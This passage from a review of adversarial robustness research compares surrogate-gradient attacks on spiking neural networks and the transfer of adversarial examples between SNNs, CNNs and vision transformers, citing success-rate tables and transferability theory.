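Researchers had already found that SNNs train well with many different surrogates. Xu and colleagues tested whether attacks are equally tolerant. They ran Auto-PGD with seven estimators on 1,000 correctly classified images per CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for ImageNet. Apart from the arctangent, the estimators were a triangle (piecewise linear), a Gaussian bell (erfc), a rectangle, the derivative of a sigmoid, a cheaper "fast sigmoid", and a piecewise exponential. These are the success rates at a budget of 0.031:

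| Estimator | Directly trained VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Converted VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Directly trained VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Spiking ResNet-18, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.6% | 94.1% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| Erfc | 90.6% | 93.1% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Piecewise linear | 89.9% | 93.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| Sigmoid | 78.8% | 41.7% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Rectangle | 75.1% | 90.2% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Piecewise exponential | 19.6% | 21.8% | 29.5% | 100.0% |
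| Fast sigmoid | 17.4% | 83.5% | 19.7% | 99.3% |

The article's text gives the first figure as 64.6%, but this must be a misprint, because the same attack already succeeded 91.3% of the time at a budget of 0.0248. A larger budget should not make it much weaker.

On the directly trained CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded more than five times as often with the arctangent as with the fast sigmoid, although the images, budget and attack algorithm were the same. Someone who had tried only the fast sigmoid would have concluded that this SNN resists more than 80% of attacks.

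The ranking also changes between networks. The fast sigmoid was the worst choice for the directly trained VGG-16 but worked fairly well on the converted one. On ImageNet the piecewise exponential came first, although it had failed on all three CIFAR networks in the table. Most ImageNet rates are too close to 100% to separate the estimators, but at the smallest budget tested (0.0062) the piecewise exponential reached 70.4%, compared with 67.8% for the arctangent and 35.1% for the rectangle. The arctangent was never far behind the best, so it is a sensible default. Xu and colleagues used it for their transfer tests and later built an attack that chooses among several estimators at each step.

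Attacks are more sensitive than training to the choice of surrogate gradient. Lun and colleagues suggest that this is because the surrogate used in training serves to optimise the weights, not to give an accurate gradient for the input. The weights can also adapt to a somewhat wrong gradient over many training updates, whereas an attacker faces a fixed network and has only a small budget.

### SNNs that have been hardened against attack

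Adversarial training, which hardens a network by training it on adversarial examples, is one of the few defences that have held up well. It also gives a second reason why the choice of gradient estimator matters, because an attack that uses a poor estimator can overstate the defence's benefit.

Xu and colleagues attacked SNNs hardened by four methods. DM adds images from a diffusion model to the training set, and FAT trains on relatively mild adversarial examples. Both come from work on CNNs. HIRE and TIC are specific to SNNs. HIRE updates the noise on the training images partway through the time steps, and TIC controls how information is distributed over those steps. The table shows how often 40 steps of Auto-PGD succeeded with the least and the most effective estimator, again at a budget of 0.031:

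| Training method | CIFAR-10, worst to best | CIFAR-100, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| DM | 34.1% to 56.0% | 44.8% to 64.3% |
| FAT | 54.6% to 73.2% | 82.2% to 90.6% |
| HIRE | 31.3% to 98.5% | 26.2% to 95.9% |
| TIC | 99.7% to 100.0% | 99.1% to 100.0% |

The HIRE network for CIFAR-100 seemed to withstand almost three quarters of the attacks that used the piecewise exponential surrogate, but only 4.1% of those that used the piecewise linear one. Most of its apparent robustness was gradient masking, meaning that the attack failed because its gradient was wrong. TIC offered practically no protection with any estimator.

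The results on HIRE also show how hard it is to pick an estimator in advance. The best estimator on CIFAR-10 was an eighth one, STDB, named after the backpropagation method that HIRE is based on, but it reached only 68.0% on CIFAR-100. Among the original seven estimators, the fast sigmoid did best on the CIFAR-10 version, at 93.6%, although it had been the worst on the undefended, directly trained VGG-16.

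DM gave the most real protection, but its SNN labelled only 66.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 89.0% for HIRE. Even against DM, the attack algorithm mattered about as much as the estimator. With the rectangular surrogate, PGD succeeded 38.7% of the time and Auto-PGD 56.0%.

### Using firing rates instead of single spikes

In 2023, Bu and colleagues took a different approach, first testing whether the timing of spikes carries any information in SNNs that classify images. They shuffled each neuron's spikes across the time steps, which changes their timing but not their number. Accuracy hardly changed. A directly trained VGG-11 fell from 93.1% to 92.2% on CIFAR-10, and a converted one rose from 93.3% to 93.4%.

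If only the number of spikes matters, an attacker can ignore individual spikes and differentiate each neuron's firing rate $r$ with respect to its average input $I$. For a neuron without a leak, Bu and colleagues use

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial I} \approx \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\beta\vartheta} & 0 \le I \le \beta\vartheta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a steady input, the firing rate would reach its maximum at $I = \vartheta$, and the slope would be zero above $\vartheta$. In a real network the input fluctuates, so many neurons whose average input exceeds $\vartheta$ still respond to changes in input. Setting β to 2 keeps their gradients nonzero. For leaky neurons, the method uses a similar function with two different slopes. This rate gradient approximation saves computation because it doesn't have to backpropagate through each time step.

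At a budget of 8/255, it raised the success rate of FGSM on an undefended spiking VGG-11 from 86.3% with plain surrogate gradients to 93.7%, and on an undefended spiking ResNet-17 from 84.2% to 92.9%. With five steps of PGD, plain surrogates already succeeded more than 99% of the time on the undefended CIFAR networks with direct encoding, which left little room for improvement.

Bu and colleagues also compared SNNs with different leak factors to a non-spiking network of the same architecture. Under FGSM with plain surrogates, the SNNs' error rates fluctuated around that of the non-spiking network, but with the rate-based gradient they were always higher. This contradicts the earlier belief that leaky spiking neurons are inherently robust.

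### Fitting the surrogate to the network

A device that runs an SNN needs the weights and the firing rule, but has no use for the surrogate from training. An attacker who extracts the network from a chip may therefore never learn which surrogate its developers used. Lun and colleagues designed their method for this case. They measure the standard deviation σ of the voltages while the network runs and use it to set the width of a bell curve:

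$$g(V) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma} \exp\left(-\frac{(V - \vartheta - b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad b = 0.5\sigma$$

When the voltages are widely spread, the curve is wide and more neurons contribute. Most neurons stay below the threshold most of the time, and the shift $b$ compensates for this. Without it, the attack would give too little weight to neurons above the threshold.

Lun and colleagues tested whether knowing the training surrogate helps an attacker. They trained a spiking ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a rectangular surrogate, then attacked it with FGSM at 8/255, using several surrogates to compute the gradient. The attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with the training rectangle, 64.1% with a rectangle twice as wide, 68.6% with the arctangent, and 79.6% with the new potential-dependent surrogate. The new surrogate also had the highest success rate on five more versions of the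 network, each trained with a different surrogate. So an attacker who doesn't know the training surrogate loses little, and may do better with a different one.

Under PGD, the difference nearly disappeared on the undefended network, where the rates were 99.8% for the training surrogate and 100% for the new one. It remained large on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, where the rates were 28.2% and 62.2%.

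One result in their supplement suggests that attacks using any of these gradients can make a network look more robust than it is. At a budget of 2/255, PGD with the potential-dependent surrogate fooled the adversarially trained network only 10.7% of the time, while the query-based Square attack succeeded 44.8% of the time. Lun and colleagues note that the network had been trained against PGD at exactly this budget. But an attacker who has the weights should be able to do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the white-box attack was probably still far from the best possible.

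### Is the robustness of SNNs overestimated?

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* that the robustness of spiking neural networks (SNNs) has been significantly overestimated. They tested only adversarially trained SNNs, because a long Auto-PGD run with a basic surrogate gradient often achieves a 100% success rate against undefended ones.

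Their method keeps the arctangent surrogate but gives every neuron its own sharpness α at every time step, and updates it for each image as the attack proceeds. To choose α, they measure how much of the surrogate's total area lies closer to the threshold than the neuron's voltage does. If the distance from the threshold is $d$, this share is

$$G(d) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha d\right)$$

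A value near 1 means that the neuron sits far out in the tail, where its gradient has almost vanished. Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that the average of $G$ stays below a chosen limit $A$ if α is no larger than

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{\pi\, \mathbb{E}[d]} \tan\left(\frac{\pi}{2}A\right)$$

The attack uses the largest α that the limit allows, since a sharper curve is closer to the real step. With $A = 0.87$, α is about 7.7 for a neuron whose voltage is on average 0.4 from the threshold, and about 31 for one at an average distance of 0.1. In practice, the attack estimates this distance with a running average over its iterations and adds a safety margin for how much the distance varies, which makes α somewhat smaller.

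They also changed the optimiser. SA-PGD adapts the step size for each pixel according to the size of its past gradients, and caps every step so that no pixel moves too far at once. These are the success rates on an adversarially trained spiking ResNet for CIFAR-10, with 100 iterations and a budget of 8/255:

| Gradient estimate | Auto-PGD | SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Rate gradient approximation | 63.9% | 65.1% |
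| Potential-dependent surrogate | 69.3% | 68.8% |
| Surrogate from training | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| HART (combines firing rates and timing) | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Adaptive sharpness | 84.1% | 88.4% |

The new combination raised the attack success rate to 88.4%, from 75.4% with Auto-PGD and the training surrogate. On CIFAR-100 the rate rose less, from 88.2% to 93.2%. The largest increase, from 78.5% to 98.6% on CIFAR-10, came with a different neuron model that has no reset. With Poisson encoding, HART did slightly better than the new surrogate.

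The methods from 2023 and 2025 both did worse here than the plain training surrogate, which contradicts the papers that introduced them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the short attacks used in the earlier studies, which favor methods that start fast over those that reach the best final result. Attack length may not fully explain the disagreement, because Lun and colleagues also reported results with Auto-PGD, and their surrogate beat the training surrogate by 71.9% to 41.4% on an adversarially trained network. The training surrogate was a rectangle in their main experiments and a triangle in the later study, so the two baselines are probably not equivalent.

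The robustness of adversarially trained SNNs does seem to have been overestimated, and even the new attack success rates may be too low, since they were still rising slowly after 1,000 iterations. The new method is only modestly slower, taking 15.4 seconds for 100 steps on a batch of 256 images, compared with 11.3 seconds for the training surrogate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues think that weak attacks also harm the defences. Developers usually generate the examples for adversarial training with five to ten steps of PGD and the ordinary training surrogate, so their SNNs learn to resist attacks much weaker than those now available.

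## How often do adversarial examples transfer to and from spiking networks?

An attacker needs an estimated gradient only when the SNN is the source model. A poor estimator may well explain a low transfer rate from an SNN, but it can't explain a low transfer rate to one.

Most of the evidence comes from a single study. Xu and colleagues tested twelve CIFAR-10 classifiers against one another with FGSM, PGD, MIM and Auto-PGD at a budget of 0.031. That makes 576 measurements (12 × 12 × 4, including each model's attack on itself), and for each pair they report the highest of the four rates. Six of the models were VGG-16, ResNet-20, BiT-101x3 and three ViTs. The other six were SNNs:

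- a directly trained VGG-16 with 20 time steps
- a directly trained SEW ResNet with 4 time steps, a type of spiking ResNet that adds the spikes entering a block to those leaving it
- a converted VGG-16 and a converted ResNet, each in one version with 5 time steps and another with 10

### From CNNs and ViTs to SNNs

| Source ↓ / Target → | Direct ResNet | Direct VGG | Converted VGG, 5 steps | Converted VGG, 10 steps | Converted ResNet, 5 steps | Converted ResNet, 10 steps |
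|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 14.4% | 65.4% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 15.2% | 67.2% | 74.6% | 74.0% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| BiT-101x3 | 8.5% | 7.3% | 7.1% | 7.5% | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| ViT-B-32 | 10.7% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.5% | 21.9% | 20.5% |
| ViT-B-16 | 8.9% | 11.9% | 11.7% | 11.5% | 18.9% | 17.4% |
| ViT-L-16 | 8.1% | 10.0% | 13.4% | 14.1% | 19.6% | 16.7% |

Examples made on ResNet-20 fooled the ten-step converted ResNet 99.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that an SNN that starts from a CNN's weights still has that CNN's vulnerabilities.

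The other rates in the table support this. When the CNN was not the parent of the converted SNN, the rate was 17 to 25 percentage points lower but still high. Examples also transferred between the ordinary VGG-16 and ResNet-20 82% to 83% of the time, so most of the overlap exists between any two ordinary CNNs in this study, and only the rest depends on the CNN being the SNN's parent. A shared architecture without shared weights seems to add nothing, since the directly trained VGG misclassified 65.4% of the examples from the ordinary VGG-16 and 67.2% of those from ResNet-20, which has a different design.

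Adversarial examples fool converted SNNs at almost the same rate as the networks they were converted from. ViT-B-32 examples fooled ResNet-20 20.3% of the time and its ten-step SNN 20.5% of the time. For ViT-B-16 the two rates were 16.8% and 17.4%, and for BiT-101x3 they were 9.7% and 9.8%. The low transfer from ViTs to converted SNNs therefore comes mostly from the difference between ViTs and CNNs rather than from spiking.

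Xu and colleagues also state that transfer between CNNs and directly trained SNNs is low. This is true of the SEW ResNet but not of the directly trained VGG, which misclassified about two thirds of the examples from the two ordinary CNNs. Examples from ResNet-20 fooled the converted VGG only about seven percentage points more often than the directly trained one. The study tested only one network of each design, so it can't show that direct training itself protects an SNN.

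### A spiking ResNet that is hard to reach

The SEW ResNet is the outlier. Examples from ViT-L-16 fooled it 8.1% of the time, and the highest rate for any other model's examples was 15.3%. Those examples came from the other directly trained SNN, a VGG, so the two SNNs are not similar in the way that two ViTs are. The VGG has far more in common with an ordinary CNN than with the SEW ResNet.

The 8.1% rate seems less remarkable given that ViT-L-16 examples fooled VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, only 9.9% of the time. The low rates from CNNs do need explaining. A stronger attack on ResNet-20 hardly improved transfer to the SEW ResNet, where the rate was 14.7% with a single FGSM step and 15.2% with the best of the four attacks. But it raised the rate for ResNet-20's own ten-step SNN from 66.1% to 99.1%.

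One possible explanation is that SEW ResNets are unusually resistant in general. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports that undefended SEW ResNets resisted attacks about as well as several leading defences, while another type of spiking ResNet did not. It attributes this to sparse gradients, where the loss responds to few input values, and finds a trade-off with clean accuracy. The SEW ResNet in the transfer study is consistent with this trade-off, since its clean accuracy of 81.1% was the lowest of the twelve. The low transfer rates also suggest that gradient masking is not the whole explanation, because examples made on other models never use the SEW ResNet's gradient.

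However, direct attacks give mixed support. With Auto-PGD, the arctangent surrogate and a very small budget of 0.0062, Xu and colleagues fooled the CIFAR-10 SEW ResNet 20.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the directly trained VGG. On ImageNet, the same attack fooled a SEW ResNet 79.7% of the time and a different spiking ResNet 67.8% of the time, the reverse of what the 2025 study would lead one to expect. At the full budget, a white-box attacker fooled the CIFAR-10 SEW ResNet about 92% of the time, so the model is not hard to attack directly, even though adversarial examples made on other models transfer poorly to it.

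### The BiT exception

Although BiT-101x3 is a CNN, its adversarial examples fooled the SNNs only 7.1% to 11.8% of the time, even less often than most ViT examples did. SNN examples fooled BiT-101x3 5.0% to 13.3% of the time. Xu and colleagues guess that the cause is how BiT-101x3 was trained. It was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, and their version takes images of an unusual size, 160 by 128 pixels.

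The guess is plausible, though the study doesn't separate pre-training from image size. The table does show that the exception isn't specific to SNNs. BiT examples fooled VGG-16 and ResNet-20 only 6.1% and 9.7% of the time, while ViT examples fooled BiT-101x3 between 42.9% and 60.4% of the time. This matches Mahmood and colleagues' earlier finding that BiT models and ordinary ResNets behave as separate groups. A converted SNN takes its weights from an existing network, so it also shares that network's low transfer with BiT.

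### From SNNs to CNNs and ViTs

With an SNN as the source, Xu and colleagues used the arctangent surrogate.

| Source ↓ / Target → | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 | BiT-101x3 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ResNet | 19.6% | 20.1% | 5.0% | 8.7% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Direct VGG | 44.0% | 52.3% | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Converted VGG, 5 steps | 76.1% | 53.4% | 13.3% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 6.5% |
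| Converted VGG, 10 steps | 73.7% | 51.5% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Converted ResNet, 5 steps | 28.6% | 57.5% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Converted ResNet, 10 steps | 41.6% | 79.3% | 12.8% | 8.8% | 8.5% | 6.4% |

No SNN's examples fooled a ViT more than 10.1% of the time. Shared weights mattered when the examples came from SNNs too, as each converted SNN's examples fooled its parent 22 to 38 percentage points more often than they fooled the other ordinary CNN. But the rates were lower than in the opposite direction. Examples from the ten-step converted ResNet fooled its parent 79.3% of the time, compared with 99.1% in reverse.

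At least part of this difference probably comes from the estimated gradient. ResNet-20's own examples fooled the three ViTs between 13.7% and 20.0% of the time, about twice as often as those of its ten-step SNN. Yet the two networks were almost interchangeable as targets, so it is hard to believe that their weak spots differ that much. The two versions of the converted ResNet point the same way. They were similar as targets, but the five-step version was a much worse source, fooling VGG-16 28.6% of the time against 41.6% for the ten-step version. (The two converted VGGs showed no such difference.)

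The older figures for converted SNNs may therefore be too low by a factor of about two. Correcting them would still leave a gap to ViTs, because the rates for the parent CNNs, which need no surrogate, were at most 20.0%. An attacker who has the parent CNN can avoid the problem by using it as the source. Directly trained SNNs have no parent to compare with, so the size of the error in their figures is unknown.

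The success rates of converted SNNs against themselves, which range from 48.7% to 68.4%, don't help to settle this because they probably contain an error or come from a different set-up. They look like a sign of bad gradients, but the ten-step VGG's examples fooled the five-step version 98.0% of the time and the ten-step VGG itself only 57.6% of the time, which makes little sense for two such similar networks. Xu and colleagues also reached 94.1% on a converted VGG with the same surrogate and budget in their separate test of estimators.

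A brief search found no study that repeats these measurements with the estimators from 2025 and 2026. The new estimators might not raise the transfer rates, since their largest gains were on adversarially trained SNNs and all twelve models here were undefended. An attack's success on the source model also doesn't reliably predict how well its examples transfer. One iterative attack fooled the directly trained VGG 89.9% of the time and the ordinary VGG-16 30.4% of the time, while MIM, another iterative attack, fooled them 88.6% and 44.0% of the time. A more accurate gradient could even make examples transfer less by fitting them more closely to the source.

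### Larger datasets give higher rates

The full table covers only CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Xu and colleagues give joint success rates for selected pairs of models. They made the examples on one model in each pair and reported the result for whichever source worked better. A joint rate can't exceed the transfer rate on the same examples, so it is a lower limit on transfer in at least one direction.

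For ViT-L-16 and the SEW ResNet, MIM gave a joint rate of 12.5% on CIFAR-10, 28.3% on CIFAR-100 and 66.1% on ImageNet. The three rates aren't strictly comparable, because the budget was twice as large on ImageNet and the SEW ResNet labelled only 60.8% of clean images correctly there. Even so, they vary too much for the 8.1% in the main table, measured on CIFAR-10, to serve as a general rate between ViTs and SNNs. The rate also depended heavily on the attack, as Auto-PGD reached only 21.0% for the same pair on ImageNet. The 12.5% on CIFAR-10 is higher than either transfer rate for this pair in the main table (8.1% and 4.8%), which suggests that the settings of a standard attack can shift these low rates by half or more.

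### What other groups have found

The transfer rates between SNNs and ViTs seem to come from this one group. One of its members, Kaleel Mahmood, also led the 2021 study of CNNs and ViTs. Other researchers have mostly tested transfer between SNNs and ordinary networks of similar design.

Sharmin, Panda and colleagues ran a small test of transfer with SNNs in *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (2019), before Xu and colleagues, who believed they were the first to analyse it. Sharmin's team gave the same adversarial examples to one ordinary network and two SNNs, and both SNNs lost less accuracy than the ordinary network. Examples made on SNNs reduced the accuracy of all three networks more than examples made on an ordinary network did, which is the opposite of the later result for converted SNNs. The attacks took only one or two steps, so these results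 may not hold for stronger attacks.

In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), Ozdenizci and Legenstein attacked converted SNNs with adversarial examples from two sources, the non-spiking parent that supplied the starting weights and a second SNN converted with a different random seed. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, examples from the second SNN reduced the accuracy of a converted network without adversarial training to 6.9%, so two such SNNs share most of their weaknesses. For one adversarially trained version, accuracy was 42.3% under attack from the second SNN and 29.8% under attack from the parent. This agrees with the finding that the parent is the better source, although Ozdenizci and Legenstein saw it only on CIFAR-10 and only with adversarially trained parents. White-box attacks always reduced accuracy more than either kind of transfer.

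In the most recent test, *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026), the attacker trains a non-spiking copy of the target from its outputs and then attacks the copy. In 9 of 12 set-ups, untargeted examples transferred less often when the target was an SNN, by about 10 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-10 the reduction was 10 to 17 points. The copies matched the target's labels on ordinary images just as well for SNNs as for non-spiking targets, so poor copying doesn't explain the difference. The random encoding of the input might, because it can change the SNN's output for the same image from one run to the next. Results for targeted examples were less consistent, with transfer to the SNN lower in five set-ups, similar in six and higher in one. These rates are hard to compare with those of the twelve-model study because the budget here was 64/255, eight times as large.

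### Spiking transformers and event cameras

All six SNNs in the twelve-model study are convolutional, so the study doesn't test whether a spiking network with self-attention would behave more like a ViT. *Time Is All It Takes* (2026) offers some evidence from event-camera recordings of hand gestures. Its attack shifts events in time. The source was a spiking VGG, and the targets were a ResNet-18 and a spiking transformer called SpikingResformer.

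When the input recorded only whether each grid cell contained an event, transfer was strong and grew with the budget. The ResNet-18 was consistently easier to fool than the transformer. When the input recorded the number of events in each cell, transfer was clearly weaker at small budgets, unless the attacker could move more events. The paper suggests that the ResNet was the easier target because its early layers and the VGG's respond to similar patterns.

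This resembles the gap between CNNs and ViTs, except that the source is a spiking network and the harder target is a spiking transformer. The result comes from one source network and one small dataset, and the attack changes the timing of events rather than the brightness of pixels, so we can't infer how often an ordinary ViT's examples would fool a spiking transformer on still images.

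## Why do the families fail on different perturbations?

An adversarial example fails to transfer when it changes the pixels in directions that strongly affect the source model's output but don't affect the target model's output enough to fool it. A short calculation shows how closely the two models must agree on these directions for an example to transfer.

### How much agreement a transfer needs

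Let $g$ be the gradient of the source's loss for an image and $h$ the gradient of the target's loss for the same image. If the target's loss is roughly linear near the image, an FGSM step on the source changes it by

$$\Delta L_{target} \approx \epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\, h_i$$

Each pixel value adds $\epsilon|h_i|$ if the two signs agree and subtracts the same amount if they differ. A white-box step on the target matches every sign, so it gains $\epsilon\sum_i|h_i|$, the most any change within the budget can gain in this approximation. If the signs agree on a share $p$ of the target gradient's total magnitude, the transferred step gains $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$ times as much.

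With $p = 0.55$, the transferred step keeps only 10% of the white-box gain, even though the two gradients agree more often than not. Whether 10% is enough depends on how far the image is from the target's decision boundary. Suppose a white-box step raises the loss by five times the amount needed to change the label. The transferred step then needs 20% of the white-box gain, which requires $p = 0.6$. At $p = 0.55$ it produces half the necessary increase in loss, so the attacker would have to double the budget. Small differences in agreement can therefore determine whether a pair of models has high transfer or almost none, though a larger budget can make up for poor agreement.

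Under the formula, transfer can also be asymmetric, because the target's gradient determines both the weights in $p$ and the size of the gain. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) likewise says that transfer depends on the alignment of the two gradients and the size of the target's gradient, which it links to the model's complexity.

Gradient size doesn't explain why ViT examples fool BiT models more often than the reverse, though. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues on CIFAR-10, white-box FGSM fooled ViT-L-16 43.7% of the time and BiT-101x3 only 14.8%, so BiT-101x3 should be the harder target. Noisy gradients don't explain it either. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that input gradients vary more between batches of images for ViT-B/16 (0.345) than for two CNNs, ResNet-18 (0.247) and DenseNet-121 (0.268). ViTs are usually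 the better source of transferable examples, even though noisier gradients would be expected to make them worse.

### Where the linear picture fails

The results for BiT-101x3 also show the limits of the calculation. The best attack on ViT-L-16 produced examples that fooled BiT-101x3 44.7% of the time, three times as often as BiT-101x3's own FGSM examples did. If BiT-101x3's loss were linear, no perturbation within the budget could increase it more than an FGSM step along its own gradient. The gradient at the clean image is therefore evidently a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away.

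A linear model does describe some adversarial behaviour well. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted PGD to a random subspace with $d$ of the image's $n$ dimensions. When the budget $\epsilon$ limits the perturbation's Euclidean length, success depends almost entirely on $\epsilon\sqrt{d/n}$, so an attacker with a quarter of the dimensions needs twice the budget. A linear classifier follows the same rule, which held closely in all the experiments. But these attacks target one model at a time and don't test whether the same perturbations fool two models.

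*TRS* (2021) extends the theory to curved loss surfaces. It calls a model β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, and it proves bounds in both directions. For a targeted attack that fools the source, the chance of transfer is at least about $C - k\sqrt{1-S}$, where $S$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients on any input and $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. The upper bound is

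$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{min}$ is the smallest loss either model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, $B$ is the largest gradient and $\bar S$ the highest cosine similarity. The bound holds only for budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive.

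If the gradients go from identical ($\bar S = 1$) to orthogonal ($\bar S = 0$), the bracket falls only from 2 to 1.71. Orthogonal gradients guarantee low transfer only if the models are also smooth, because two decision boundaries can run very close together even if the gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. Both bounds depend on extreme values over all inputs, so they are a qualitative guide and can't predict transfer rates for real networks.

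In the same paper, a group of CIFAR-10 models trained only to have orthogonal gradients still labelled 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM with a budget of 0.02. Fifty steps of PGD at half that budget reduced accuracy to zero. With a smoothness penalty added in training, accuracy under the same PGD attack was 50.5%. These results show that an iterative attack can find a weakness that the gradients at the clean image don't reveal, although they aren't transfer rates, because the attacks were white-box attacks on the whole group.

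Two models can also share only some of their weaknesses. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a search for many orthogonal directions that each raise a model's loss. According to a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a large percentage of these directions transferred. The review also reports the view that classifiers which rely on the same weak features fail on the same perturbations. This leaves open why two models would rely on the same features.

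### Is self-attention the cause?

The contrast between local filters and global attention cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial examples also transfer poorly between BiT models and ResNets, which are both CNNs.

In a recent test, a network without self-attention was nearly as hard to fool as a ViT with adversarial examples made on a CNN. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, ran MIM on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs and a budget of 16/255. One of their targets was MLP-Mixer-B/16, which cuts the image into patches as a ViT does but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of self-attention. The examples fooled it 37.2% of the time, compared with 29.3% for ViT-B/16, 45.7% for Swin and 67.7% to 90.4% for five CNNs. These rates include a few of each target's ordinary errors, because the images were selected only for being labelled correctly by ResNet-50.

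The best-controlled comparison comes from Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar accuracy (79% to 83%), excluding any trained with extra data or a teacher model. They attacked each with 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 and averaged the transfer rates in the two directions for every pair, which hides any asymmetry. A regression on 13 design features estimated which differences between two models best predicted low transfer. The most important was the basic type of network (CNN, transformer or MLP), so architecture matters even among models with similar accuracy and no extra training data. First-layer design and input size mattered about as much as the presence of attention layers.

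Hwang and colleagues also grouped the models into ten clusters by how adversarial examples transferred between them. Plain ViTs shared a cluster with ResMLP-S24, which has no self-attention. ConvNeXt-T, the transformer-like CNN that the newer benchmarks left out, shared a cluster with Swin rather than with the ResNets. So ConvNeXt seems closer to transformers than ordinary CNNs are, as expected if the gap depends on design details rather than on convolution itself.

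### Can a ViT behave like a CNN?

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi showed in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (2020) that self-attention can implement convolution. Mahmood and colleagues restate the argument. Suppose each head gives all its attention to the position at one fixed offset, for instance the one directly to the left. Apart from a constant, the layer's output at position $q$ is then

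$$\sum_h X_{q-f(h)}\, W^{(h)}$$

where $f(h)$ is the offset of head $h$ and $W^{(h)}$ its weight matrix. This is a convolution with one filter position per head, so a 3 × 3 filter takes nine heads.

The proof shows only that a ViT could have such weights, which might make it fail on the same images as a CNN. Many different weight settings classify well, and nothing in the training loss favours a head that ignores image content and always attends to the same offset. The scale would also differ, because the heads of ViT-B-16 operate on patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Nine such heads would combine 3 × 3 patches, an area of 48 × 48 pixels, whereas an early CNN filter covers only a few pixels.

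Mahmood and colleagues looked for evidence of what ViTs actually learn by plotting decision regions. For an image $I$ they computed

$$I' = I + x\,g + y\,r$$

where $g$ is the model's own loss gradient and $r$ is random noise orthogonal to it. They varied $x$ and $y$ and coloured each point by the label the model returned. On CIFAR-10, the ResNets kept the correct label only in a small area around the original image. The ViTs kept it along the whole axis of random noise, and their regions had a different shape. Mahmood and colleagues conjecture from this that ViTs may not learn to act like CNNs in practice.

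The plots are weak support for that. They cover only one image per dataset, and each model's own gradient defines the horizontal axis, so plots for two models show different slices of the space of possible images. Models with different-looking plots could still share many adversarial examples outside both slices. A slice can also miss a model's adversarial examples entirely. For example, the ImageNet plot for BiT-152x4 contains no errors, although PGD fooled that model on every test image. Plotting two models along the same two directions would be more informative.

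### Patches and image size

Patch size affects transfer even between ViTs. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B-16 examples fooled ViT-L-16, which is twice as deep but has the same patch size, 88.9% of the time. They fooled ViT-B-32, which has the same depth but larger patches, only 57.1% of the time. White-box FGSM fooled ViT-B-32 slightly more often than it fooled ViT-B-16, so the lower transfer rate isn't simply due to ViT-B-32 being more robust. In the other direction, ViT-B-32 examples fooled ViT-B-16 84.1% of the time, so a difference in patch size doesn't always hinder transfer.

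The clusters also make patch structure a plausible cause. The plain ViTs and ResMLP-S24 begin by cutting the image into patches 16 pixels wide, while Swin and ConvNeXt-T begin with patches 4 pixels wide. ViT-B with 32-pixel patches is in another cluster, among several CNNs. But networks that start with patches also tend to use the same normalisation and activation functions, so the clusters do not establish that patch structure is the cause.

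The two ImageNet versions of ViT-L-16 share a design but differ in image size, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. Examples made on the 224-pixel version fooled the 512-pixel version 64.5% of the time, and examples made on the 512-pixel version fooled the 224-pixel version 43.4% of the time. Between different ViTs at the same size, the rate was about 90%. Shrinking an image loses detail, which may explain why transfer from 512 to 224 pixels is worse. Enlarging an image discards much less, so the drop to 64.5% probably has another cause. At 512 pixels, each patch covers only about a fifth as much of the scene, and the weights have adapted to that scale.

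So a difference in input size can lower transfer substantially, even between models of the same family. It can't explain the whole gap between CNNs and ViTs, because ResNet-50 examples also transferred poorly to ViT-B-16 when the ViT took standard 224-pixel images.

### Fine texture or broad shapes?

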